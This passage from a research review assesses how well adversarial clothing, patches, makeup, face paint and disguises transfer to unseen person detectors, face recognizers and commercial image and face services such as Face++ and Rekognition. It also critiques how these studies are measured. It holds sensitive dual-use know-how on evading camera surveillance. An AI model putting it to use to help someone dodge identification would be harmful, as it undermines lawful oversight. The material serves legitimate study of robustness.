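Other groups may have had failures similar to those Bagley and colleagues admitted and left them out without saying so. If so, the published rates for physical transfer are too high on average.

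Huang and colleagues filmed printed clothes with a Hikvision surveillance camera at heights of 3 and 5 metres. YOLOv5 missed people wearing their own pattern in 392 of 525 images (74.8 per cent), but they had made that pattern on YOLOv5, so this result doesn't measure transfer. A comparison garment with Hu and colleagues' texture, apparently the released YOLOv2 version, may be more relevant. The detector found its wearer in 8 per cent of cases when standing and 53 per cent when walking, and found people in plain clothes every time. If the detector was YOLOv5, as the rest of the experiment suggests, a four-year-old pattern transferred well in the physical world, at least when the wearer stood still.

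The other two physical tests provide little evidence about transfer. Yan and colleagues printed a 24-centimetre patch and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, but do not name the detector. Their longest distance was 1.5 metres, closer than most people come to a surveillance camera. Long and colleagues claim a success rate above 80 per cent across real surveillance scenes, but support it with example images and videos rather than a count of missed frames.

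| Work | Surrogate | Measure | Digital result on other models | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Each of eight detectors | mAP left | Under 1 to 44 | Unnamed detector, up to 1.5 m |
| Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Frames missed | 85–95% | 63–84% on four unseen models |
| Long and colleagues | Unknown | Drop in detections | 38–54%, perhaps partly white-box | Example images and videos |
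| Huang and colleagues | Each of five detectors | Images missed | 4–87% | 75% on the surrogate |
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv2 | AP left | 27–78 | Too weak to report |

Apparently no one has published a count of the papers that test printed garments on unseen detectors. Of the six papers from 2025 and 2026 whose physical tests appear above, only the one by Zhou and colleagues gives success rates for named unseen models in its main results. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues also ran such tests but put the results in a supplement.

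The shortage is partly due to the difficulty of physical experiments, which *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes as slow, laborious and hard to control. The paper instead presents a simulated benchmark with 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Simulation makes comparisons fairer, but it can give misleading results for printed cloth, as the results for Deformable DETR show.

### Why reported rates run high

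The same patch can score very differently in different groups' tests. Yan and colleagues measured an average precision of 6 for YOLOv2 against a Thys patch, while Bagley and colleagues measured 25. Both used INRIA photographs, with the detector's own clean output as the reference. In the simulated scenes of *AdvTiles*, the Thys patch succeeds 12.6 per cent of the time. Details such as the size and position of the patch could account for much of the variation, so comparing success rates across papers is risky.

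Requiring a detector's box to fit closely can inflate the miss rate. Researchers usually count a detection only if the box sufficiently overlaps a box marking the person's true position. They measure this overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, YOLOv2 "missed" people wearing a blank white patch in 17 per cent of images when the required IoU was 0.5, in 42 per cent at 0.7 and in 99 per cent at 0.9. The detector had mostly found these people but drawn a slightly inaccurate box, which still counts as a detection for an operator who wants to know whether somebody is there.

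Confidence thresholds differ too. Zhou and colleagues use 0.3, both Huang and colleagues and Long and colleagues use 0.5, and Zhu, Zeng and colleagues use 0.6. Quaranta (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, found that success rates with patterned drones rose with the threshold. Zhou and colleagues' results are more impressive in this respect because they combine a low confidence threshold with a required IoU of only 0.1.

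The lack of a plain-garment comparison is a bigger problem for their results. Suppose a detector misses a share *c* of people in ordinary clothes and a share *m* of people wearing the pattern. The share of otherwise successful detections that the pattern prevents is

corrected rate = (m − c) / (1 − c).

Long and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the drop in detections divided by the number of clean detections. Most other papers report only *m*. Huang and colleagues also give plain-clothes figures for some tests, so we can see how much the correction matters. The first two rows below come from simulated weather, with a pattern made on YOLOv2. The last two come from Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving research that combines several cameras and successive frames.

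| Test | Missed with pattern | Missed without | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 42% | 6% | 38% |
| Clear night | 79% | 31% | 70% |
| Sparse4D-v3, Huang and colleagues' pattern | 65.8% | 36.0% | 47% |
| Sparse4D-v3, an older pattern (AdvReal) | 36.2% | 36.0% | 0.3% |

The older pattern in the last row does almost nothing to hide its wearer from a modern detector, though without the comparison it would seem to succeed more than a third of the time.

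The correction also matters when comparing detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests camouflage across YOLO models and scores each model against its own performance on reference patterns. The smallest and largest models differ by about 20 AP points on these patterns, so raw scores would reflect detector quality as well as attack strength.

For Zhou and colleagues' outfit, the camera angle makes the missing comparison more serious. They filmed from about 65 degrees above the horizontal, and many detectors probably handle that angle badly because people usually photograph each other at eye level. In their simulations of the weakest older attack, YOLOv3 missed the person in 7 per cent of frames at 40 degrees and 53 per cent at 70 degrees. Much of that increase probably came from the detector missing people at the steeper angle whatever they wore.

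A camera also records a passing wearer from many angles. In Huang and colleagues' physical tests, patterns made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions but failed almost completely from a few angles behind the wearer. Bagley and colleagues found that neither their patch nor the Thys patch reliably hid real people who turned or moved to the side.

### From missed frames to lost tracks

Averaging over frames hides these brief failures, which an operator's tracker can use. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted the clips in which the detector never found the wearer. On YOLOv3, the printed outfit succeeded in 86 per cent of frames, but only 39.6 per cent of clips had no detections. If the roughly 180 frames of a clip were independent, almost no clip would have been free of detections, so the detections must cluster in certain clips or moments. Zhou and colleagues do not report the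 clip figure for the unseen detectors, but it is probably lower, since the outfit succeeded in fewer frames on each.

Whether a short detection is enough to follow someone depends on the tracker. Huang and colleagues tested their pattern with four trackers, whose failure rates were between 5 and 15 per cent for people in plain clothes. With the pattern, ByteTrack and DeepSORT, which both depend on boxes from a detector, failed in 89 and 57 per cent of cases respectively. The longest gap in DeepSORT's track grew from 10 frames to 74.

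QDTrack, which also learns to match people's appearance between frames, failed in only 29 per cent of cases. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected, failing in 6 per cent of cases compared with 5 per cent for plain clothes. Once a person or another system has marked the target, SiamRPN++ searches each new frame for an area that looks similar, without running a person detector. A bright, unusual shirt could make that search easier.

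These results do not show how well a transferred pattern would work against a tracker. Huang and colleagues do not state which detector supplied the boxes, so it may have been the one they used to make the pattern. A pattern that hides its wearer in fewer frames would leave the tracker more boxes to link together.

### If the cameras run YOLO

Most of the patterns above, including Weckert's shirt, come from YOLO models, so they would be more likely to work if many commercial systems used similar detectors. Yan and colleagues write that YOLO is widely used for video surveillance, but give no figures. The claim is plausible because YOLO is fast, and software that processes video from many cameras at once needs a fast detector. Public data on which detectors surveillance products use seem to be lacking, and in Berlin even the name of the model is secret.

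None of the papers above, including those with physical tests, reports a success rate for a vendor's person-detection software. Huang and colleagues recorded with a commercial surveillance camera but ran open detectors on the footage instead of the manufacturer's analytics. A vendor may start from a public YOLO model and retrain it on its own footage, which would change the model by an unknown amount. The vendor may also add defences, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tests clothing against detectors that have them.

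An evader with reliable evidence that a camera runs YOLO would still have a lot to guess, because the name covers about a decade of models with different backbones and ways of predicting boxes. When people wore the pattern that Huang and colleagues made using YOLOv2, the smallest YOLOv8 model still detected 64 per cent of them and the smallest YOLOv12 model detected 92 per cent.

The size of the model might be easier to guess. A camera that analyses video on its own chip has limited computing power, so it probably runs a small version, while a central server could run a large one. Size made a large difference in Bagley and colleagues' digital tests, where the Thys patch cut average precision to 35 on the smallest YOLOv5 but only to 81 on the largest.

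## Do makeup and disguises transfer between face recognition models?

Face disguises made against one open recognizer can fool others, but published results vary widely. In a 2021 corridor test, computed makeup cut an unseen recognizer's identification rate from 48 per cent of frames to 1 per cent. In a 2026 test with face paint, ten recognizers still matched the painted faces 80 per cent of the time on average. Part of the effect in such tests comes from covering skin, which requires no access to any model.

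### What a face disguise has to achieve

A person detector judges each picture on its own. A face recognizer compares it with stored photos, using the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the operator holds photos g₁ to gₙ of the wearer, a simple system identifies them when

maxⱼ cos(f(x), f(gⱼ)) ≥ t,

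where x is the camera's picture, f is the recognizer and t is the threshold. The disguise has to lower the similarity to every stored photo, and the evader rarely knows which photos those are. Suppose a painted face scores 0.25 against the selfie that the evader used at home, and 0.22, 0.31 and 0.44 against three photos held by the police. At a threshold of 0.38, the third photo gives the wearer away.

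The operator can also weaken a disguise by changing the stored photos, as Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues found in *Adversarial Mask* (2021). With ArcFace, a widely used open recognizer, faces in blue medical masks had an average similarity of 0.40 to embeddings made from ordinary photos of the same people. Adding copies of those photos with masks drawn on raised the similarity to 0.55.

Operators choose the threshold to limit false matches with strangers. Zolfi and colleagues set theirs at 0.38, which let about 1 per cent of strangers match. An evader who lowers the score on a surrogate model from 0.70 to 0.40 cannot tell whether that is enough to avoid a match.

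The evader also has to guess how the system crops the face, because a separate detector finds the face before the recognition model processes it. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered 3,000 photos to fool ArcFace, then tested them on the same ArcFace model with different face detectors. Nearly every attack succeeded when the attack and the system used the same detector, but the success rate fell to 22 per cent with the worst mismatch. These were faint pixel changes, though, and coarser patterns such as paint are probably less affected by a different crop.

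### Makeup and masks in a corridor

Printed glasses frames from 2016 are one of the best-known wearable attacks, but *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that they failed against state-of-the-art recognizers. Two 2021 studies, which both filmed people walking, had more success.

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues used FaceNet, an older open recognizer, as their surrogate. Their software marked the areas of a participant's photo that most influenced the match. The researchers added everyday makeup to those areas in a photo editor until FaceNet no longer recognized the person, and a makeup artist then copied the result onto the participant's face.

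Twenty participants then walked past two corridor cameras connected to an ArcFace system that held two photos of each person. The system recognized participants in 47.6 per cent of the frames where it found a face when they wore no makeup, 33.7 per cent when they wore random makeup and 1.2 per cent when they wore the computed makeup.

This looks like very strong transfer, but ArcFace missed the bare faces in more than half of the frames, so many of them were probably near the threshold already. One passage also names an ArcFace model as the surrogate, which contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a slip. If it were correct, the test would not measure transfer.

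Zolfi and colleagues made one pattern for everybody and printed it on face masks. Thirty participants walked along a corridor once with each mask.

| Worn | Frames in which ArcFace recognized the wearer |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask showing a stranger's lower face | 28.4–30.9% |
| Mask with computed pattern | 4.6–5.7% |

The system counted a person as identified only if it recognized them in seven of ten successive frames. By that rule, the computed fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 participants, while none of the other masks hid more than five.

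The live system ran the same model that the researchers had used to make the pattern, so these are white-box results. The researchers later ran faces cropped from the videos through other models and found a similar effect, but those models all had the same basic network design and differed only in depth or training method.

In digital tests, a mask made on the 100-layer version lowered the average similarity to 0.17 on the 50-layer version and 0.28 on the 18-layer version. A mask tailored to each person lowered similarity by only about 0.1 more than the universal mask. This suggests that an evader does not need the operator's photos, or even photos of their own face, to make a working pattern.

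### Face paint against ten recognizers

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more broadly in *Adversarial Camouflage*. They used four surrogate models to optimise the width, angle and colours of painted stripes and chevrons, then tested the patterns on ten recognizers, including the surrogates. Seven of the ten were convolutional networks, which process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three were transformers.

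In the first digital tests, patterns sometimes worked better on another model than on the surrogate they were made on. The best chevrons made on TransFace, a transformer, cut its accuracy to 47 per cent, but chevrons made on FaceNet cut it to 36 per cent. The optimiser had evidently not found the best pattern for TransFace.

The researchers then used an image generator to add the most promising patterns to 92 photos, and finally painted three patterns on 20 volunteers. They took 1,120 photos in five poses and two distances. The table shows how often the recognizers still matched photos of the same person when the face had the best pattern, which came from TransFace.

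| Recognizers | Generated images | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, two versions | 4–16% | 49–55% |
| IResNet trained on synthetic faces, two versions | 4–37% | 68–79% |
| IResNet trained on real faces, three sizes | 12–31% | 80–97% |
| Transformers, three designs | 44–50% | 91–94% |
| Average of all ten | 26% | 80% |

The simulation suggested that the pattern would prevent about three quarters of matches, but on real faces it prevented about one fifth. The simulation was more reliable for ranking patterns, since the one that did best in the generated images also did best on skin.

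The transformers recognized painted faces better than most of the convolutional networks did, but two of the IResNets trained on real faces recognized 95 and 97 per cent of them, slightly more than any transformer, so architecture explains only part of the difference. Training data may matter as much, since these IResNets and TransFace learned from the same collection of real faces.

Most of the loss in effectiveness came from moving to real skin, not from changing models. TransFace matched 91 per cent of the painted faces, so the paint would usually have failed even for an evader with white-box access to that model.

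The conditions favoured the recognizers. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, the researchers took all photos of each person on one day, and they tuned the thresholds to that day's unpainted photos. Paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold but did not always push them across it. Several volunteers could not unlock their phones while painted, perhaps because phone makers set strict thresholds. Guetta and colleagues used corridor video, which was much harder for the recognizer and may explain why their makeup appeared so much more effective. They also designed the makeup for each face, while every volunteer here wore the same patterns.

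### A forehead patch and a phone screen

FaceNet was also the easier target in a test by Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. They developed a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores from ArcFace, then filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63 to 72 per cent of frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to make the patch, did so in 92 to 99 per cent. As with person detectors, the choice of target seems to matter more than the choice of surrogate. The paper gives no physical result for people without the patch, so some of these errors may have had other causes.

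In both studies the researchers had every target model on their own computers. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they could not inspect. They made patterns using three open recognizers and displayed them on a phone that five volunteers held near their mouths.

The camera failed to name the right person in 48 to 56 per cent of trials with their two versions, and in 24 to 28 per cent with three earlier methods, including one by Zolfi and colleagues. A phone covers less of the face than a mask, so this is a weak test of the mask design. All five rates are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that each is based on about 25 results.

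### Disguises made without a model

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked six product designers what they would wear to avoid recognition. The designers proposed 120 ideas without being briefed on how the software works, and the researchers tried 50 concepts on themselves. Nineteen fooled every set-up the researchers tried. All the successful concepts hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks that left these visible failed, as did most makeup.

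The team turned the successful ideas into seven disguises. Three were snoods, thin fabric tubes pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shine light at the camera, and two hats that light up the face.

Fourteen people first wore the disguises past three cameras. At a gate with a camera at face height, both recognizers identified everybody without a disguise and were more than 70 per cent accurate for seven of the ten disguise conditions (light-up items counted twice, once with the lights on and once with them off). In a hall with the camera in a high corner, only one recognizer exceeded 70 per cent, and only for bare faces and one hat with its lights off. In a corridor with patchy lighting, the same recognizer exceeded 70 per cent for bare faces, that hat and the snood with lines.

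The larger trial tested 39 participants (22 white, 9 brown and 8 black) only at the gate, the hardest setting for an evader. Each system held one portrait of every participant and identified the person in a video as the one it recognized in most frames. The researchers tested six older open recognizers in 54 combinations with face detectors and distance measures. They later tested three newer recognizers, then added 3,000 strangers to the database of the best one, QMagFace. The table shows the share of white participants the systems identified correctly.

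| Disguise | Best older system | QMagFace | QMagFace with 3,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Halo hat, lit | 55% | 32% | 24% |

The first column shows the best result from the 54 combinations for each disguise separately. A real operator has to choose one combination for all disguises and would probably do worse.

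QMagFace removed much of the protection that snoods had provided a year earlier, but adding strangers to the database restored most of it while barely affecting the identification of bare faces. A disguised face is less similar to the wearer's own portrait, so a larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who is a closer match. One person changes the results for the brown and black participants by 11 to 13 percentage points, so those figures are rough. Still, with the larger database, QMagFace identified only one person in goggles in each group.

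In Petrelli and colleagues' data, accuracy for black participants fell from 88 per cent without a disguise to 75 per cent with the lit halo hat, a smaller loss than for white participants. They nevertheless write that the hat made black participants easier to recognize.

When a disguise works, the system may mistake the wearer for somebody else. In videos of disguised people, the older systems wrongly matched people to one participant, a bearded man from India, about 950 times. Longer watchlists make such errors more common. Petrelli and colleagues cite a British police evaluation that found a false match rate of one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces and one in 6,000 with 10,000. Operators can raise the match threshold to reduce these errors, but that makes evasion easier.

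Petrelli and colleagues argue that research on computed attacks misses the complexity of live recognition. They say the usual test takes a frontal photo of a seated person and adds the pattern with software. A live camera sees a moving person from changing angles in uneven light, and the software can fail to find the face or to match it. A mask with a false nose and mouth failed in their laboratory, although Zolfi and colleagues had succeeded with a mask. Petrelli and colleagues infer that Zolfi's mask worked because its pattern exploited weaknesses in the model.

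The hall and corridor results support their point about setting, as does the gap between generated and real paint in the study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. But they overstate how artificial earlier work was, listing the mask study among those that apply patterns to photos, although its 30 participants wore printed masks in front of a surveillance camera.

The trial also included no computed pattern, so it cannot show whether one would have done better than a snood at the gate. Live conditions do not consistently favour either side, because paint loses some of its effect on real skin, while a high camera or bad light weakens the recognizer.

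### How much of the effect is occlusion?

A computed pattern also covers part of the face, so researchers compare it with an unoptimised covering in the same place to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the face. The table shows how often the recognizer still identified the wearer.

| Test | Bare face | Covering not computed | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guetta and colleagues, makeup | 47.6% | 33.7% (random makeup) | 1.2% |
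| Zolfi and colleagues, fabric mask, white-box | 74.8% | 53.0% (blue mask) | 5.7% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, paint, average of ten | 99.5% | 94.9% (random pattern) | 80.2% |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, FaceNet, digital patch | Not given | 84.1% (grey rectangle) | 13.6% |

In the three tests that also report recognition of bare faces, covering the face without a computed pattern accounts for 24 to 32 per cent of the total drop in recognition, and the pattern accounts for the rest. Zolfi and colleagues confirmed this by digitally drawing a blue mask over the mask with the computed pattern in their videos, which raised recognition from 5.7 to 57.3 per cent, about the level for a real blue mask. On the commercial camera, too, a black, white or randomly patterned phone screen did not prevent recognition.

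The balance depends on how much of the face the covering hides. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of photos of people with and without ordinary tattoos or face paint. Both ArcFace and a commercial system did worse on the decorated faces, especially where the decoration covered a large area. The snoods hid more of the face than any pattern in the table above, and the older recognizers identified at most about half of their wearers.

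The image on the covering also matters. The masks printed with a stranger's lower face roughly halved recognition compared with a plain blue mask, without any optimisation. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' digital tests, a patch showing another person's forehead fooled FaceNet for 68 per cent of image pairs but ArcFace for only 6 per cent, so the success of this method also depends on the target model.

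For someone without access to the operator's model, hiding the eyes and nose has a clear advantage over a computed pattern. Hiding them removes information that every recognizer uses, so it does not depend on two models sharing the same weakness. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint.

The main drawback of a covering is that people notice it. Guetta and colleagues point out that security staff often ask people to remove hats or glasses for an identity check, but makeup in everyday colours is unlikely to raise suspicion.

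## How well do attacks transfer to commercial image and face services?

Anyone with an account can send an altered photo to a cloud image service and see the answer, so these services are the closest outsiders come to testing transfer on a proprietary model. In a large 2022 study, attacks built using open models caused four services to miss the object in 6 to 23 per cent of images on average. A newer attack puts a wrong label chosen by the attacker in the answer for 92 per cent of images. Results on face services are weaker. One attack protected 72 per cent of photos in the usual laboratory test but only 13 per cent on Face++, a commercial face recognition service.

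### Untargeted and targeted success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. To fool an image labeller about a photo of a zebra, an untargeted attack only has to get rid of the label "zebra", while a targeted one might have to produce "goose". Zhu and colleagues reason that the targeted attack is harder because it has to move the image both away from its own category and towards something that models the attacker has never seen would classify as a goose.

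In face recognition, an untargeted attack is called dodging, and it stops the altered face from matching the person's own photos. A targeted attack, called impersonation, makes the face match one particular other person. An evader only needs dodging. Impersonation does not guarantee dodging, because the altered face can score above the match threshold for both the evader and the target.

### Four cloud services in 2022

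Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They tested two tasks, recognizing objects from ten categories and classifying faces as male or female. Google did not offer the second. For each task, they altered the same 200 photos using all 180 combinations of 20 surrogate classifiers and nine attack algorithms, which produced 36,000 images.

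The services return lists of scored labels, and their vocabulary differs from the surrogate's, so Mao and colleagues chose by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct for each category. They ignored labels that scored below 50 per cent on Google and AWS, or below 10 per cent on Aliyun and Baidu, which give many labels low scores. If no correct label was left, they counted the untargeted attack as a success. If the service also returned the surrogate's wrong label, they counted a targeted success.

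The table shows averages over the 18 surrogates that used the same basic design, ResNet, and all nine algorithms.

| Service | Object missed (untargeted) | Surrogate's wrong label given (targeted) | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

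These are the rates for an attacker who picks a setting at random. The best algorithms did about 7 points better than average on the object task. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten categories and the hand-made lists.

The untargeted rates include whatever errors the services make on unaltered photos. Mao and colleagues chose thresholds that kept accuracy on such photos high, but did not subtract the remaining errors.

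Much of the untargeted effect may come from simply degrading the image, because random patterns fooled all four services more often than the optimised attacks did on average. The researchers moved every pixel value up or down at random by a tenth of its full range, a change faintly visible as noise, and redrew the pattern until it fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. Google then missed the object in 39.1 per cent of images, Baidu in 36.7, Aliyun in 25.4 and AWS in 16.5.

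### Which laboratory findings held

Mao and colleagues tested six earlier findings about transfer on the commercial services, and one held. Attacks that change the image in a single step transferred better than those that adjust it many times. This fits the idea that long optimisation adapts the attack to quirks of the surrogate model.

Two earlier findings held only partly. Targeted attacks had success rates above zero on every service, although earlier work had concluded that they almost never transfer. Allowing larger changes to each pixel helped, but the total change across the image predicted success much better than the largest change to any one pixel.

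The other three failed:

- VGG, an older network design, had seemed to be the best surrogate, but no design was consistently best against the services.
- Making the surrogate more confident in its wrong answer, measured by its raw output scores, did not reliably help. The gap between its final probabilities was a better guide.
- Simpler surrogates were not always better. A VGG network with 16 layers fooled the services about 8 points more often than versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers.

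The last result contradicts Demontis and colleagues less than it seems to, because they measured complexity by how unevenly a model's error changes, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters. A separate test on a local model also supported the earlier finding that targets with larger gradients are easier to fool.

Mao and colleagues also found that pretraining surrogates on a large photo collection lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks on the object task by 1.8 points and raised that of targeted attacks by 2.0 points. The single similarity number *r* in the linear example above is therefore too simple for real services, because a higher *r* should raise both rates.

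The choice of target service explained about 65 per cent of the variation in untargeted success on the object task, and the choice of algorithm explained another 24 per cent. The surrogate's depth and training explained almost none of it. The target matters more than the surrogate, as it does with person detectors and face recognizers.

### Newer attacks on image services

In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) altered 1,000 photos using one ResNet surrogate and sent them to Google Cloud Vision. A combination of existing techniques changed the service's top label for 75.6 per cent of the photos, and adding their own method raised this to 85.2 per cent.

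Liu and colleagues tested their targeted scaling attack, S4ST, on three services. They tried to make each service detect a street sign, goose, parachute, hippopotamus or cannon in 100 photos, which gave 500 altered images per service.

| Service | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% |
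| Average | 69.6% | 91.7% |

An attack counted as successful if the target or a near-equivalent appeared anywhere in the list of labels. On Google, the near-equivalents included "ducks" for a goose and "snout" for a hippopotamus. On Baidu, none of the unaltered photos produced a target label. Liu and colleagues did not report this check for the other two services. But a photo of something else should rarely be labelled "hippopotamus" by chance, so the targeted success rates probably need little correction.

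They also asked models that can describe pictures to choose the best of six labels. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that has since been replaced, chose the attacker's label for 38 per cent of images on average when the attack used one surrogate, and for 70 per cent when it used several.

These rates cannot be compared directly, because each group counted success differently. In an invented example, Google labels a photo of a zebra "zebra" (96 per cent) and "wildlife" (92). After an attack aimed at "goose", it returns "wildlife" (90), "zebra" (84) and "ducks" (62).

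| Rule | Condition for success | Success here? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, untargeted | No correct label scores above 50 | No |
| Mao and colleagues, targeted | The surrogate's wrong label scores above 50 | Yes, if "ducks" counts as goose |
| Liang and Xiao | The top label changes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | The target or a near-equivalent is in the list | Yes |

Three of the four rules can count the attack as a success even though the service still recognizes the zebra. Part of the rise on Google from 23 per cent in 2022 to 85 per cent in 2023 must therefore come from the change of rule. Differences in counting cannot easily explain the rise in the success rate of targeted attacks on Google, from 10 to 86 per cent. Liu and colleagues also changed each pixel less, by at most about 6 per cent of its range compared with 10 per cent in the 2022 study.

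### Face services

An attack that works on image labeling may not work on face recognition. Liu and colleagues tested faces only on open recognizers and had to remove parts of their method because face photos vary little in scale.

Most attacks on commercial face services come from research on protecting photos people post online. Some methods change the pixels slightly, while others digitally add makeup. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found two main faults in how 13 such methods are evaluated.

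The first difference is how the input photo is prepared. Most of the papers shrink the whole photo, or a box around the face, to the size the recognizer needs. Deployed systems find the face, locate points such as the eyes and nose, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and then crop it. This resampling can destroy fine pixel patterns. In one test, shifting the sampling grid by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut a standard attack's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. With realistic processing, the same attack's dodging rate fell from 55 to 24 per cent on four older recognizers and from 41 to 2 per cent on three newer ones.

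Attacks also did much worse on commercial services than in the usual laboratory test. The standard attack protected 72.0 per cent of photos in that test, 13.0 per cent with realistic processing and 13.1 per cent on Face++. Two attacks that scored 100 and 72 per cent in the usual test scored 18 and 8 per cent on Amazon Rekognition.

An attacker can largely avoid this loss by including the alignment step while optimising the pattern, as LowKey, a tool for cloaking photos, did in 2021. Using only open surrogates, Parlayıcı and colleagues raised success on Face++ this way by 27 points for one attack and 43 for the other.

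The second fault is that ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 or earlier. On whole photos, these thresholds let 2.3 to 5.4 per cent of strangers match instead of the intended 1 per cent, which makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two makeup methods on open recognizers, correcting the thresholds cut impersonation success from 30 to 14 per cent for AMT-GAN and from 32 to 15 per cent for DiffAM. DiffAM's own paper reports 76 per cent, and the rerun left most of that gap unexplained.

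Even on unaltered photos, Face++ wrongly matched 1.7 per cent of 300 pairs of different people, at a threshold documented as allowing 0.1 per cent. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.8 per cent. The success rate of an impersonation attack on Face++ should be compared with the measured false-match rate, not with zero.

The baseline for dodging is how often the service fails to match two unaltered photos of the same person. The usual test misses this error because it compares the altered photo with its own original, and an unaltered photo would match itself perfectly. A real system holds other photos of the person. In a laboratory test with up to nine other photos per person, the standard attack still lost 27.5 points under realistic processing.

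*AEGIS* (2025) reports a baseline. It alters 3D face avatars and uses Face++ to compare a frontal image of each with a genuine reference. Face++ counts a confidence above 62.3 as a match.

| Avatar | Average confidence | Still matched |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.9 | 100% |
| Smallest alteration | 67.9 | 71.7% |
| Medium alteration | 33.0 | 0% |
| Largest alteration | 21.9 | 0% |

These results are much better for the attacker than the 13 per cent above. A pattern on a 3D model has to work when rendered from many angles, so it may depend less on one pixel grid. The size of the alterations probably matters too, since the smallest one failed for most avatars.

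Average confidence is a poor measure on its own. In *AEGIS*, more than a quarter of avatars escaped a match even though the average was 67.9, just above the threshold. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports only average confidence for its impersonation attacks on Face++ and Aliyun, so readers cannot tell how many would have succeeded.

### What the cloud tests leave out

In all these tests, the attacker uploads a digital file, so the altered pixels reach the service exactly as designed. A worn pattern usually loses part of its effect before it reaches the software, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues found with face paint. The phone-screen test by Leonenkova and colleagues comes closest to real use.

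The tests also measure different tasks from those an evader faces. None of the image-service tests measured whether the service could detect a person in the picture, which a patterned shirt is meant to prevent. The 2022 gender test is weak evidence about face recognition. In Microsoft's Face service, for instance, the models that detect facial attributes cannot identify anyone, according to the company's *Transparency note*.

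A service sold to developers may also differ from the software that police use. New York's police department (NYPD, 2026) allows only trained investigators to use its face recognition technology, so outsiders cannot send it test photos. The department says that the US standards agency NIST routinely evaluates the technology for efficiency and accuracy. But accuracy on ordinary photos may not predict resistance to attack, since the four cloud services ranked differently on accuracy than on robustness in 2022.

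Commercial services also change over time. Amazon says its service keeps learning from new images, so the 2022 figures may apply to models that no longer exist.

### Closing public access

Outsiders have lost access to at least one major face service. From 21 June 2022, customers needed approval to use Microsoft's celebrity recognition and the identification and verification features of its Face service, according to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Microsoft gave existing customers a year to apply.

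Microsoft's current terms are narrower. According to *What is the Azure Face service?*, only "managed customers and partners" can use the service, and they must apply through a form. Microsoft also forbids use of the service by or for US police departments. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that in 2024 the company clarified a similar ban for its Azure OpenAI service and barred police worldwide from using that service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras.

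Other services remain more open. Liu and colleagues could test Azure's image labels through a public demonstration page, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could still test Face++ and Rekognition in 2026.

When a face service closes, evaders lose some useful feedback. They can no longer test a finished disguise on it or improve one by trial and error, the way Kaznacheev and colleagues developed their forehead patch against ArcFace. But that feedback is about one company's service, which may not be the one the cameras use. US police departments, for example, are barred from using Microsoft's. Evaders can also keep improving their attacks on open models, which has produced gains of 27 and 43 points on Face++.

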